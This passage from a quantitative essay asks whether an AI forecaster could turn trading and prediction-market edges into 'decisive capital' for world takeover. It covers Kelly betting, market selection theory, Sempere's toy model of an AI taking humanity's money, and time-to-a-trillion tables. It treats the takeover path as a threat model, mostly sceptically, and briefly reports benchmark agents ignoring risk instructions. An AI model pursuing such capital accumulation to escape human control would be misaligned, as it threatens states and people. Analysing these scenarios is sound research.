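The best evidence that some models forecast better than the market comes from the archive that Gu and colleagues used, which contains 94,453 forecasts by 18 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol beat the market's Brier score by a statistically significant margin. In simulated betting at the recorded bid and ask prices, the proper-betting rule earned returns of 39%, 29% and 27% respectively on the money staked, assuming that the bets didn't move prices. These returns don't measure how fast a bankroll would grow.

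One version of GPT-5.5 also returned 17%, although it was slightly less accurate than the market. A less accurate model can still profit if it is right often enough when its forecast is far from the price.

### Futures prices without names

An AI that trades futures, shares or currencies has to find patterns in price data, which is a different skill from researching news events. Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026), in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, tested how well AI agents find such patterns in November 2026, on a platform they run. The agents received 178 daily measurements for each futures contract, with the contracts' names and the dates hidden so the models couldn't rely on remembered market history. They had to predict which contracts would do best relative to their volatility over roughly the next month.

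Each agent started with a virtual $10 and could bet it on its predictions in four rounds, each covering about a year of data. With the same prompts, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 20.2% on average, Kimi K3 11.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 2.2%. None of the agents beat the platform's benchmark model, which gained 28.2%.

The platform paid each agent its stake multiplied by a score that rewarded accuracy and originality. Nobody took a position in any contract, so these gains aren't investment returns.

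In a separate experiment without staking, four Claude models made predictions whose median rank correlation with the actual results was between 0.108 and 0.134 when the models had the most freedom. If a correlation of 0.12 counts as skill per bet in Grinold's law, each independent bet adds an average of 0.12²/2, or about 0.007, to the natural log of the bankroll, so money would double in about 96 bets before costs.

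With twelve such periods a year and ten effectively independent contracts, the yearly Sharpe ratio would be about 1.3 and the doubling time about ten months. The number of contracts is only an illustration, and Bencsik and colleagues point out that estimating a real return would also require specifying a portfolio, trading costs and a limit on the amount invested. Their benchmark also shows that a conventional model could find the same kind of pattern.

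### Why the results differ

Betting costs differ greatly between tests. KellyBench's bookmaker margin is high, the Kalshi accounts paid exchange fees, and the futures platform charged nothing. The returns all exclude the cost of running the models. Grady and colleagues estimate that one season with a model like GPT-5.4 costs about $2,000, more than twelve times the profit of the Gemini account on Kalshi. Model costs matter less with a larger bankroll, since a forecast costs the same whether the stake is $1 or $10,000.

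Access to evidence probably explains much of the difference between the ForecastGym and FABench results. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which took part in both, clearly trailed the market in ForecastGym, where it could read only the text a search service returned. In FABench it could make up to 100 searches and page requests per question, and it was among the most accurate models on the full set of questions. Of the eight FABench models, those that read more pages gained more from research. However, the two tests used different questions, and FABench relied partly on live web searches made after the events. It screened those pages for later information, and a version that used only older archived material kept about four fifths of the improvement from research.

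Tao and colleagues also used an AI judge to identify the causes of the largest gaps between the models and the market. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models hadn't seen as to evidence they had misread. In one case, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales for an album. Traders were already paying 99 cents for a contract that would pay $1 if sales exceeded 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. The models sometimes had the advantage. In another contract, new reviews pushed a score above the threshold, and the models' forecasts rose sharply while the market stayed below 50 cents.

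Poor staking made some of the losses much worse. In seven of the 25 KellyBench runs, the model wrote code for Kelly's formula but never used it to place bets. One Kimi K2.5 run ended with the model accidentally staking 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton. In Prediction Arena, the models often ignored instructions about risk, and the only limits that held were those built into the software, such as a cap of 15% of the account per market.

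Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of staking by replaying one archive of Raven-Agent's forecasts under several rules. Staking $10 on every apparent edge lost 10.7% of the money staked. Staking in proportion to the gap between forecast and price lost 55.5%, because many of the largest gaps came from mistaken forecasts. A rule that filtered out doubtful bets and staked a quarter of Kelly on the rest made 15.9%. That gain is weak evidence of an edge because it comes from 42 trades, and even after filtering, the forecasts behind them had a Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by forecasting 50% every time.

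On the futures platform, eight agents misread practice data from an unusual year in which the normal patterns reversed. They inverted their predictions before staking on them, and 24 of the 25 stakes they placed this way lost. Half of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents made the simpler mistake of never staking anything.

Nearly all of these samples are small. When Grady and colleagues resampled Opus 4.6's daily results, about a third of the simulated seasons ended in profit, even though the model lost money on average. Running more copies of a model doesn't necessarily add much evidence. In one futures experiment, the results of different Opus 5.5 agents had a correlation of 0.81, so eight agents provided about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones.

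Stronger models probably do better, but the tests measure this poorly because they use different questions and rules. They also cover only models that existed in 2026, so they don't limit what later models could earn. On the archive that Gu and colleagues used, the Brier score of one version of GPT-5.2 was 0.044 worse than the market's, two versions of GPT-5.5 were about 0.006 worse, and GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.003 better. The models didn't all forecast the same questions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

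## When the forecaster owns a large part of the market

A forecaster with a small account can take the market price as given. As the account grows, its bets push the price towards its own forecast, and the traders on the other side have less money left to lose. Both effects slow compounding and eventually stop it.

### A price weighted by wealth

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, studied a prediction market without fees in which everyone bets full Kelly. They proved that the price at which the bets on the two sides balance is the average of the traders' beliefs about the event, weighted by wealth.

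The result follows because a Kelly bettor in effect divides all their wealth between "yes" and "no" in proportion to the probability they give each. If the traders have $1 in total, the money on "yes" is the sum of each trader's wealth times their probability of "yes". The winning side collects the whole dollar, so that sum is also the price of a contract that pays $1 if the event happens.

Suppose a forecaster with $10 correctly gives an event a 60% chance, while a crowd with $90 gives it 50%. The price is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 50 = 51 cents. The forecaster stakes $1.84 on the event and the crowd stakes $1.76 against it, so each side buys the same number of contracts. The forecaster ends up with $11.76 if the event happens and $8.16 if it doesn't.

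In general, let p be the true probability, which the forecaster knows, c the crowd's belief and m the market price. If the event happens, the forecaster's wealth is multiplied by p/m and the crowd's by c/m. The price cancels in the ratio of the two, so if w is the forecaster's share of the wealth, the odds w/(1 − w) are multiplied by p/c when the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − c) when it doesn't. The average change in the logarithm of these odds is D(p||c), the relative entropy between the truth and the crowd's belief, however rich the forecaster already is. In the example it is 0.0201 per bet, the same as for the 60% coin.

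*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) covers any number of traders and outcomes. If two traders never change how they divide their money among the outcomes, the log of the ratio of their wealth grows at a rate equal to the difference between their relative entropies from the true probabilities.

### The S-curve

Since the logarithm of the odds rises at a steady average rate, the typical wealth share after n bets satisfies

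w/(1 − w) = (starting odds) × e^(Dn).

While w is small, the share itself grows exponentially. Near 1 it levels off, so the whole path has the shape of an S.

Suppose a forecaster starts with one hundred-millionth of the money in a market and has D = 0.005, as when the true chance is 55% and the crowd says 50%. The odds have to grow by a factor of 100 million to reach even, when the forecaster owns half the money. The natural logarithm of 100 million is 18.4, and dividing that by 0.005 gives about 3,700 bets.

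| Bets made | Typical wealth share | Price, in cents | Forecaster's growth rate per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 50.0 | 0.0050 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 670,000 | 50.0 | 0.0050 |
| 2,000 | 0.02% | 50.0 | 0.0050 |
| 3,000 | 3.2% | 50.2 | 0.0047 |
| 3,700 | 50% | 52.5 | 0.0013 |
| 4,000 | 83% | 54.1 | 0.0001 |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 55.0 | almost 0 |

The forecaster needs about 2,770 bets to own 1% of the market and only another 920 to own half. The number of bets needed to reach half varies widely with luck, with a standard deviation of about 1,200.

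The last column falls because the forecaster's growth rate depends on the gap between the truth and the price. When the forecaster holds a fraction w of the market's wealth, the price has moved a fraction w of the way from the crowd's belief to the truth, so the remaining gap is 1 − w times the original. Growth depends on the square of the gap, so the growth rate is about (1 − w)² times the original. With half the market's wealth, the forecaster's money grows about a quarter as fast as it did at the start.

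The forecaster's winnings can't exceed what the other traders had. Assuming that the price stays at 50 cents breaks this limit, because it gives the forecaster 720 times all the money in the market after 5,000 bets. Beygelzimer and colleagues derive a corresponding limit on how much more accurate than the price a trader can be. A trader's final share of the wealth equals its starting share multiplied by e to the power of its total lead over the price in log score. Because no share can exceed 1, that lead can never exceed the natural logarithm of 1 divided by the starting share, whatever the outcomes. For a starting share of one in 100 million, the limit is 18.4, so a forecaster who reinvests everything can beat the price by an average of 0.005 per question for at most about 3,700 questions.

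The model assumes that traders ignore their own effect on the price. Ignoring it makes little difference to a small account, but it slows the growth of a large one. A forecaster with half the market and a small gap would stake about a third less if it allowed for the effect, and its average log growth on the next bet would be about a third higher.

### Rivals and a crowd that improves

A forecaster also has to share the winnings with anyone equally good. Two traders with the same beliefs gain and lose in the same proportion, so the ratio of their wealth never changes. If a rival in the worked case has the same forecasts and starts with 1,000 times as much money, the two together own half the market after about 2,300 bets instead of 3,700. But the smaller forecaster never gets more than about 0.1% of the market without more starting capital.

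The crowd's average belief, weighted by wealth, can also improve without any trader changing their mind. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that wealth moves between Kelly bettors exactly as probability moves between hypotheses under Bayes' rule, with each trader's starting share of the wealth as the prior probability that the trader is right. They simulated 100 traders with equal money and randomly chosen beliefs about a repeated event whose true chance was 50%. After the event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, the richest traders were those whose belief was near two thirds. Over 150 rounds, the price closely followed the share of rounds in which the event had happened.

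A newcomer with better forecasts therefore faces a more accurate price if the existing traders disagree with one another and have been betting for a long time. The gap D can shrink before the newcomer is rich enough to affect the price.

### Market selection

Economists have long used a similar argument to explain why prices should be accurate. Paul Cootner wrote in 1964 that traders who forecast better than average would grow richer, so their forecasts would have more and more influence on the price and bring it closer to the true value. Lawrence Blume and David Easley later named this the market selection hypothesis.

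Their 1992 result supported it only in part. If all traders save at the same rate, a trader who maximises the expected logarithm of next period's wealth eventually owns everything. If nobody follows this rule, the winner need not be the most accurate forecaster. But traders in that model didn't choose how much to save. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let them choose, and found that among equally patient traders, the accurate ones end up richest and the inaccurate ones disappear from the market.

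Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to markets that are complete, meaning that traders can bet on every possible outcome. In their survey *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), they sum up the simplest case with a survival index for each trader:

ln β − D(truth||belief).

Here β is the trader's discount factor, the weight on spending next period relative to spending now. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market ends up with a share of zero. The index doesn't include attitudes to risk. A cautious trader with correct beliefs places smaller bets but loses nothing to others who share those beliefs, because traders who agree on the probabilities have little reason to bet against each other.

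The index measures patience and accuracy on the same scale. A trader with logarithmic utility spends a share 1 − β of their wealth each period. In the worked case, the forecaster's accuracy advantage is 0.005 per bet, so it can spend about 0.5% more of its wealth per bet than the crowd does without its share of the market's wealth tending to shrink. If it spent 0.6% per bet on computing while the crowd reinvested everything, its share would shrink toward zero even though it knows the true probabilities.

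### When worse forecasters survive

Without complete markets, the better forecaster may have no way to bet on what it knows. Blume and Easley give an example in which two traders can buy only one asset. The first correctly believes that it will double their money, and the second believes that it will triple it. The optimist saves more and buys more. After ten periods, the first trader's share of the pair's wealth has fallen from half to 1.7%. A contract that paid off only if the return was lower than the optimist expected would let the first trader profit from the optimist's mistake.

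The survey also notes that in an economy that grows without limit, the shape of people's utility functions affects who survives. *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (Borovička, 2020) reports another exception. When a model separates investors' dislike of risk from their willingness to put off spending, traders with worse beliefs can survive or even take over for a broad range of plausible settings.

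Small stakes can also save bad forecasters from ruin. Kets, Pennock and colleagues (2014), in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, simulated a market with two traders betting on an event that has a 60% chance. One trader always believes the chance is 30%, and the other always believes it is 80%. At full Kelly, the second trader, who is closer to the truth in relative entropy, ends up with all the money, and the price settles at 80 cents. When both stake a hundredth of the Kelly amount, both survive, and the price averages 60 cents. As the second trader gets richer, the price rises above 60 cents, so betting against the event becomes profitable and the first trader wins some money back.

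This protection depends on neither trader being right. Kets and colleagues prove that if the true chance is 80% or more, the second trader takes everything even with small stakes. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the related point that a market which selects its single most accurate trader loses the accuracy it could have gained by balancing opposite errors.

Bradford DeLong and three co-authors argued in 1991 that noise traders, who trade on worthless signals, could survive as a group because a lucky few would grow rich enough to make up for the rest. Blume and Easley reply that this works only with infinitely many traders. In any finite group, even the lucky traders eventually lose their gains, for the same reason that average wealth is a misleading measure for someone who stakes everything on every toss.

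Most of these exceptions do little to protect other traders from a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, reinvests all its winnings, bets full Kelly and can trade on every outcome. According to Blume and Easley, such a trader eventually owns the market. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) calls this process "excessively slow" in a model calibrated to an economy where investors disagree only about its average growth rate. Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013), in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, found that selection is much faster when investors can trade many assets. An investor who misjudged expected returns by 20% lost almost 95% of their wealth in about 25 years. With many assets, there are more chances to bet against each mistake, so this is another case where breadth raises growth.

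### When the losers learn

The S-curve assumes that the crowd keeps making the same mistake for thousands of bets. Easley and colleagues study markets in which the traders learn. A trader's regret is the difference between their total log growth and that of the best fixed division of money chosen with hindsight. The ratio of two traders' wealth depends only on their starting wealth and the difference in their regret. A trader survives only if their regret stays within a fixed amount of every rival's.

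By this standard, even a good learner loses to a forecaster who knows the truth from the start, but it can lose extremely slowly. Suppose the crowd begins without knowing the chance of a repeated event and estimates it from the results by Bayes' rule. Its total shortfall after T bets is about half of ln T, instead of D × T. A forecaster who starts with one hundred-millionth of the money needs a total lead of 18.4 to own half, which takes roughly 10 quadrillion bets against this crowd, compared with 3,700 against one that never learns.

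The comparison is extreme because the event is always the same. If every question is new, the crowd has less to learn from past results. It can still discover that its forecasts are too close to 50%, or notice which trader keeps winning and copy that trader's bets.

A crowd that learns can also overtake the forecaster. Suppose the true chance is 55% and the forecaster always says 54%. This error lowers its growth rate by only 0.0002 per bet, but it never goes away, while the crowd's estimate keeps improving. After about 20,000 bets the crowd has made up its early losses, and from then on the forecaster falls further behind. Easley and colleagues prove that a Bayesian whose list of possible models leaves out the true one eventually loses everything to any learner whose average regret goes to zero, however small the Bayesian's error. They suggest that such a trader should keep comparing its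 results with those of a slower but safer learning method, and switch if it falls too far behind.

### Sempere's toy world

The forecaster Nuño Sempere built a small model of an AI that takes all of humanity's money by betting. He was replying to Sebastian Benthall, who had argued that limits on prediction rule out an intelligence explosion. In *On the Recalcitrance of Granularity and Knowledge Integration*, Sempere suggests that people can't distinguish probabilities that differ by much less than 1%, and that a machine with more computing power might manage 0.1%.

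In Sempere's toy model, humanity has $100 trillion and the AI has $1,000. Each round, they bet on an event whose probability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The humans round the probability to the nearest 1% and the AI to the nearest 0.1%. They bet at odds halfway between their two estimates (the geometric mean), and the AI sizes its stake by Kelly's rule. Sempere reports that the AI can take over within two million bets.

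The small-edge formula gives a similar answer. The humans' rounding error is equally likely to be anything up to half a percentage point in either direction, so its average square is 0.01²/12, or 0.0000083. The odds are halfway between the two estimates, so the AI's edge is half the gap between them, and its squared edge is a quarter of the squared gap. After a small deduction for the AI's own rounding, the average squared edge is 0.0000020. Dividing by 2p(1 − p), which is the same as multiplying by about 5.3 on average over the events they bet on, gives a growth rate of about 0.00001 per bet.

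Turning $1,000 into $100 trillion means multiplying it by 100 billion, which has a natural logarithm of 25.3. If the logarithm of an AI's wealth grows by an average of 0.00001 per bet, this typically takes about 2.5 million bets. The AI would have about a one in four chance of getting there within two million, so Sempere's figure of two million is somewhat low but the right order of magnitude.

Setting the price halfway between the AI's estimate and the humans' puts the AI at a disadvantage. In a market where wealth sets the price, an AI with $1,000 could bet at the humans' odds. Its edge would be the whole gap between the estimates instead of half, so its wealth would grow about four times as fast and reach half the money in the market after about 600,000 bets.

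Other features of the toy world favour the AI far more. Sempere's program tracks only the AI's fortune, not whether the humans can cover the next bet, and it doesn't limit the size of a bet. With $1 trillion, the AI would stake about $2.5 billion on a typical event near even odds. In a real order book, each additional contract tends to cost more than the last, which Gu and colleagues call liquidity loss, so beyond some size the bet isn't worth enlarging. Suppose no bet could exceed $1 million. The AI's edge near even odds is about 0.25%, so once it reached the limit it would earn about $2,500 per bet, however rich it was. Earning $100 trillion at that rate would take 40 billion bets.

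Trading costs would stop it even sooner. Sempere calculates an average gain of 0.12 cents on a contract that pays $1, and Kalshi's fee on a 50-cent contract is about fourteen times that.

The humans also never learn the AI's estimates, although in this world they could do so at once from the odds of each bet. Someone who has rounded a probability to 50% and sees odds that imply 50.2% can work out that the AI believes 50.4%. If the humans adopted that number, they and the AI would have nothing left to bet on.

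The other bettors could also refuse to bet, and in theory they should. Beygelzimer and colleagues cite the no-trade theorems, which imply that a rational trader facing other rational traders shouldn't bet on a private opinion, because the price already reflects at least as much information. People trade anyway, but they might stop after losing to the same opponent a few hundred thousand times. Even betting less would help. If the crowd staked a tenth of Kelly, it would move the price only as much as a full-Kelly crowd with a tenth of the money. The price would then be halfway between the crowd's belief and the forecaster's when the forecaster owned 9% of the wealth, instead of 50%.

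Sempere presents the model as an example of how a small difference in precision can be exploited, and says he doesn't expect computers to take over by reading more decimal places. To show that the advantage could matter in practice, he cites a high-frequency trading firm that sometimes processed five million trades a day. At that rate, the AI in his toy world would own everything in about twelve hours.

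## How long it would take to build decisive capital

Profits are harder to make in real markets than in Sempere's toy world. Estimating how long it would take to build decisive capital in real markets requires a target sum, a starting sum and a growth rate that a forecaster could plausibly sustain.

### What counts as decisive

Decisive capital, meaning enough to override states and rivals, is based on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom defines this as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination", according to *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading guide to one of the book's chapters. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* takes the term to mean that humans can't stop an AI from doing what it wants. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale gives a more specific test, which is that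 the holder of the advantage must be able, and politically willing, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own.

None of these definitions gives a sum of money. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano comes closest, in a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's guide. He thinks a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, the equivalent of a $10 trillion budget. At 1,000 times, the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries. A reader called diegocaleiro thinks Christiano's requirement is too strong, because control of the right armies might be enough, and armies are a small part of the world economy.

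Some current totals give a sense of scale. The world's listed shares were worth about $159 trillion at the start of December 2026, as implied by IANS's *India's share in global market cap rises to one-year high* (2026), which values American listed companies at $79.7 trillion, or 50.1% of the world total. The world's bonds came to $160.7 trillion in 2025, according to SIFMA's *Capital Markets Fact Book*. The US government spent $6.8 trillion in the eleven months from October 2025, according to the official estimate in The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast that nine large cloud companies, which are building most AI infrastructure, will invest $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027.

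By these standards, $1 trillion is a low threshold. It is about 0.6% of the value of the world's shares, seven weeks of American federal spending, or one year of investment by the nine cloud companies.

### The time to a trillion

If typical wealth grows at a rate of g a year, it multiplies by e^(gt) in t years. Setting this equal to the target divided by the starting sum gives

time = ln(target/start)/g.

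Turning $1 million into $1 trillion takes a millionfold increase, and the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8. Under ideal conditions g is S²/2, so the log of a forecaster's wealth grows by an average of 2 a year if S = 2. Its median wealth then reaches $1 trillion after 6.9 years, which is also the average time it takes to get there. The standard deviation of that time is about 2.6 years, so luck could easily move the date a few years either way.

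| Yearly Sharpe ratio S | $1 million to $1 trillion | Standard deviation | At half Kelly | Starting with $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 111 years | 42 years | 147 years | 55 years |
| 1 | 27.6 years | 10.5 years | 36.8 years | 13.8 years |
| 2 | 6.9 years | 2.6 years | 9.2 years | 3.5 years |
| 3 | 3.1 years | 1.2 years | 4.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 5 | 1.1 years | 5 months | 1.5 years | 7 months |

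Betting half Kelly takes a third longer because the money grows at three quarters of the full Kelly rate. Starting with $1 billion instead of $1 million only halves the time. At S = 2, that saves about three and a half years, slightly less than the forecaster would save by raising S from 2 to 3.

A company can start with more capital if it persuades outsiders to invest. SpaceX raised $86.2 billion when it listed its shares in the second quarter of 2026, according to SIFMA's *Research Quarterly*. A forecaster with S = 2 who started with that much would need about 15 months to reach $1 trillion. Most of the profit might belong to the investors, but the company would control the money, which could matter more than owning it.

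The choice of target matters little for the same reason. At S = 2, raising the target from $1 trillion to Christiano's $10 trillion adds 14 months. Targets also rise over time. World share values increased by 8.2% in the year to November 2026. If the target rose at that pace, a forecaster with S = 2 would need 7.2 years instead of 6.9, and one with S = 1 would need 33 years instead of 27.6.

The forecaster's own circumstances can cause longer delays. At S = 2, learning its edge while betting would add about ten months, by the shrinkage rule. A limit on borrowing would cause a much longer delay. If volatility is 10% and the same forecaster can take positions of at most twice its wealth, its wealth grows at a rate of only 0.38 a year and it needs 36 years.

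Thorp's record is also a reason for caution about the table. In 28 and a half years, his partnership and its successors turned a dollar into about $180. Full Kelly growth at their apparent Sharpe ratio of about 2 would have turned the same dollar into more than five trillion trillion dollars, which no market could have paid out.

### Two per cent a day

*Potential bottlenecks to taking over the world* is a short story in which a man called Brian asks his AI, Pinky, for a plan to take over the world. Pinky replies that it would take at least 15 years. It says the stock market will help but doesn't expect to rely on it, because prices are fairly accurate and Brian and Pinky have little money to start with. In the discussion after the story, a reader objects that Pinky underrates the market. The reader thinks an AI that combined many sources of information could make 2% a day by anticipating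 what other traders will do.

Growth of 2% a day multiplies wealth by 147 over 252 trading days. At that rate, which is 4.99 a year continuously compounded, $1 million would become $1 trillion in about 2.8 years. A full Kelly bettor would need a Sharpe ratio of about 3.2 to grow this fast, and the account would gain or lose around 20% on an ordinary day.

The reader may have meant an average profit of 2% a day, which is less impressive. At full Kelly, volatility drag cancels half the average profit, so typical wealth would grow by about 1% a day. The Sharpe ratio would be about 2.2, and reaching $1 trillion would take five and a half years.

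Both versions soon produce implausibly large sums. A forecaster with $1 trillion that still made 2% a day would earn $20 billion in one trading day. After another year at that rate, it would have $147 trillion, nearly as much as all the world's listed shares are worth.

The story's author replied that an AI could probably earn such returns on a small account, but that they get much harder at scale. Another reader explained that the market has "exhaustible gradients". Suppose a drug company's shares cost $10 and the forecaster correctly predicts that they will be worth $20 after a clinical trial. It can profit only from shares that other people will sell for less than $20, and its own buying pushes the price up. If the price rises steadily from $10 to $20 as it buys, it pays $15 on average and makes $5 a share instead of $10. Once the price reaches $20, it can't profit by buying more.

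The first reader answered that an AI could look for another underpriced share. Hedge funds have a limited number of analysts, whereas an AI can double its research capacity by running on more hardware. It would run out of opportunities only when the market had become about as accurate as the AI, and by then it would probably account for a large part of trading. The critic conceded this but added that most price movements are random or follow no pattern that any algorithm could find.

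The critic also suggested a way around the randomness. Some hedge funds look for companies in financial trouble, bet against their shares and then publish what they have found. Publication moves the price, so the fund doesn't have to wait for the market to notice. An AI might be very good at this, but the method still depends on finding companies with hidden problems, and the number of those is limited.

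### A ceiling on yearly profit

Another fictional AI stops compounding its money within days because it runs short of opportunities. In *The Last Invention of Man*, a story by the physicist Max Tegmark published in Nautilus, a secret research team has its AI do piecework on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each dollar spent on computing earns more than two, and customers pay after about eight hours, so the money doubles in that time. At that rate, $1 million would become $1 trillion in less than a week.

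But the team soon uses up much of the supply of tasks. It can't earn more than about $1 million a day without attracting attention, and at that rate, earning $1 trillion would take more than 2,700 years. The team next considers the stock market but decides against it, partly because new rules on derivatives limit what it could do and partly because selling its own products would pay better. It starts a media company, which takes in over $100 million a day after three months. Even if all of that were profit, earning $1 trillion would take about 27 years.

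Real forecasters presumably face a limit of the same kind. Let C be the capacity ceiling, the most a forecaster can take from the markets in a year, however much capital it has. Its money compounds at rate g until it earns C a year, which happens when its wealth reaches C/g. After that it earns a constant C. If growth is smooth, the total time is

time = ln(C/(g × start))/g + (target − C/g)/C.

Suppose g is 2 and C is $10 billion. The forecaster turns $1 million into $5 billion in 4.3 years. Earning the other $995 billion needed to reach $1 trillion takes another 99.5 years at $10 billion a year, for a total of about 104 years.

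| Yearly Sharpe ratio S | No ceiling | C = $1 trillion | C = $100 billion | C = $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.6 years | 27.6 years | 32 years | 118 years |
| 2 | 6.9 years | 7.1 years | 15 years | 104 years |
| 3 | 3.1 years | 3.5 years | 12 years | 101 years |
| 5 | 1.1 years | 1.8 years | 11 years | 100 years |

If profits are capped at $10 billion a year, raising S from 2 to 5 shortens the time needed to build decisive capital by only about 4%, because a better forecaster reaches the cap sooner but then earns no more than a worse one. Starting capital also makes little difference. The account that makes 2% a day would reach the cap after about 18 months, when it held $2 billion.

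If the forecaster invested the money it couldn't use for trading and earned 5% a year, the 104 years would shrink to about 40. Most of the final fortune would then come from ordinary investment returns, which need no forecasting skill.

Nobody knows the most a superhuman forecaster could earn in a year. One point of comparison is Virtu Financial, a high-frequency trading firm that Sempere cites in *On the Recalcitrance of Granularity and Knowledge Integration*. Virtu earned $732 million in a year by trading more than 11,000 assets on at least 225 exchanges. A forecaster that could earn no more than that each year would need over 1,300 years to build decisive capital.

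At the other end, $1 trillion a year would be about 0.6% of the value of the world's shares. Spread evenly over all shareholders, a loss of that size might go unnoticed in a good year. The World Federation of Exchanges' *FY 2025 Market Highlights Report* puts the rise in share values during 2025 at 18.5%, or over $23 trillion. But the forecaster can make that money only where it finds a mistaken price and someone willing to trade at it, and there may not be $1 trillion worth of such mistakes each year.

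In the wealth-weighted market of Kelly bettors, a forecaster could build up much more capital before its growth slowed noticeably. If all the world's shares formed one such market, a forecaster with $1 trillion would own 0.6% of it, and its capital would grow only about 1% slower than at the start. But that model assumes everyone bets on every question with all their money. In reality, only a small part of the world's wealth is available to trade on any particular pricing mistake.

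### An edge that lasts

The estimates also assume that S stays constant for years, which requires the forecaster's log scores to stay ahead of the market's. In 2026, AI forecasters at best roughly matched prediction-market prices, so a large and lasting lead would be new.

People who expect an intelligence explosion point out that AI can improve itself. KatjaGrace asked her readers why people expect invested money to grow steadily but intelligence to explode. One of them, SilentCal, answered that an AI can invest in improving its own mind, an entirely new field of investment. If a forecaster's Sharpe ratio started at 1 and doubled every year, $1 million would become $1 trillion in about 2.6 years, compared with 27.6 years if the ratio stayed at 1.

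Another reader, Apteris, argued that even people with good tools would fall behind, citing a chess match in which the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, helped by an older chess program, lost 3.5 to 0.5 to a newer one. A trader with last year's AI might do equally badly against this year's, but rivals could catch up by getting the newer AI too. The essay *Keeping capital is the challenge* predicts that financial institutions will become so good at trading with AI that nobody else will be able to trade against them effectively. If so, the forecaster will have to beat prices set by other AIs rather than by people with ordinary tools.

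*The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why AI profits might disappear. In its model, human traders each receive a private but unreliable signal about what an asset is worth. AI traders receive no signals and learn by trial and error how much to buy at each price. They begin with different strategies but all converge on the same one, so they move the price against one another. As the number of AI traders grows, each one's profit falls to zero. The most sophisticated humans always earn more than the AIs because they can learn from prices as well as from their signals.

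This result depends heavily on the AI having no private information, which Dou and colleagues withheld to isolate what an AI can gain by learning from prices. The result is a good reason to doubt that an AI could get rich by studying price charts that its rivals can also study. It has little bearing on the AI in the 2% discussion, which would use data from Google or an intelligence agency to work out how patients in a drug trial were doing.

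How long the lead lasts matters as much as how large it is. Bostrom's historical examples of technology projects had leads of a few months to a few years, according to KatjaGrace's summary. A forecaster with S = 2 would need to keep its edge for 6.9 years, longer than these leads, while one with S = 5 would need 1.1 years.

Even a gradual decline in its growth rate can keep a forecaster from reaching $1 trillion. Suppose the forecaster begins with S = 2 but rivals catch up, so that its growth rate halves every two years. Its typical wealth then levels off at about $320 million. It would reach $1 trillion only if its growth rate took at least 4.8 years to halve. With the same two-year halving, a forecaster that begins with S = 5 would still reach $1 trillion in 1.4 years.

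### Enough independent bets

A forecaster with 51% accuracy needs 10,000 independent bets a year to reach S = 2 and 62,500 to reach S = 5. Markets offer that many trades, and Virtu alone sometimes processed five million a day.

Virtu made very little on each trade, however. If every trading day had been that busy, its $732 million would have come to about 58 cents per trade. The bets a firm can make in such numbers tend to last for seconds and involve small sums. Bets that can absorb billions of dollars, such as those on interest rates or major currencies, are far fewer, and many depend on the same economic news. A forecaster could therefore have a very high Sharpe ratio on a small account but a mediocre one on a large account.

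The reader who defended 2% a day thinks an AI can get round this by running more copies of itself because, the reader argues, two hedge funds with ten employees each get twice the results of one. That is plausible if the copies study different companies. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, as the Opus agents in the futures experiment did, so their bets tend to lose at the same time.

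As with the 10,000 simultaneous bets, even a very weak correlation caps the Sharpe ratio at the skill per bet divided by the square root of the average correlation.

| Chance of being right at even odds | Highest correlation that allows S = 2 | Highest correlation that allows S = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 60,000 |
| 55% | 1 in 400 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 60% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 625 |

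A forecaster with a small advantage on every question would find it very hard to keep correlations that low. A forecaster with a large advantage on fewer questions has more room for error, so a superhuman forecaster would probably do better with a few thousand excellent bets than with millions of marginal ones.

### People willing to take the other side

Every dollar the forecaster makes by beating the market comes from someone who does worse than the market. At S = 2, the forecaster would take about four months to grow its capital from $500 billion to $1 trillion, and other traders would lose $500 billion to it in that time.

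The volume of trading seems large enough to build decisive capital. Investors traded an average of 16.9 billion American shares a day in the third quarter of 2026, according to SIFMA. Many traders don't claim to forecast prices better than anyone else. A pension fund may sell shares to pay pensions, and an airline may buy oil futures to protect against a price rise. Such traders will accept a small loss in return for trading when they need to.

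One participant in the 2% discussion thinks an AI could make money from trading indefinitely. It would profit from short-term trades until other people became afraid to trade for anything but the long term. After that, it would earn the spread between buying and selling prices whenever people had to trade for economic reasons. The participant expects this spread to be large because few others would dare to compete with the AI.

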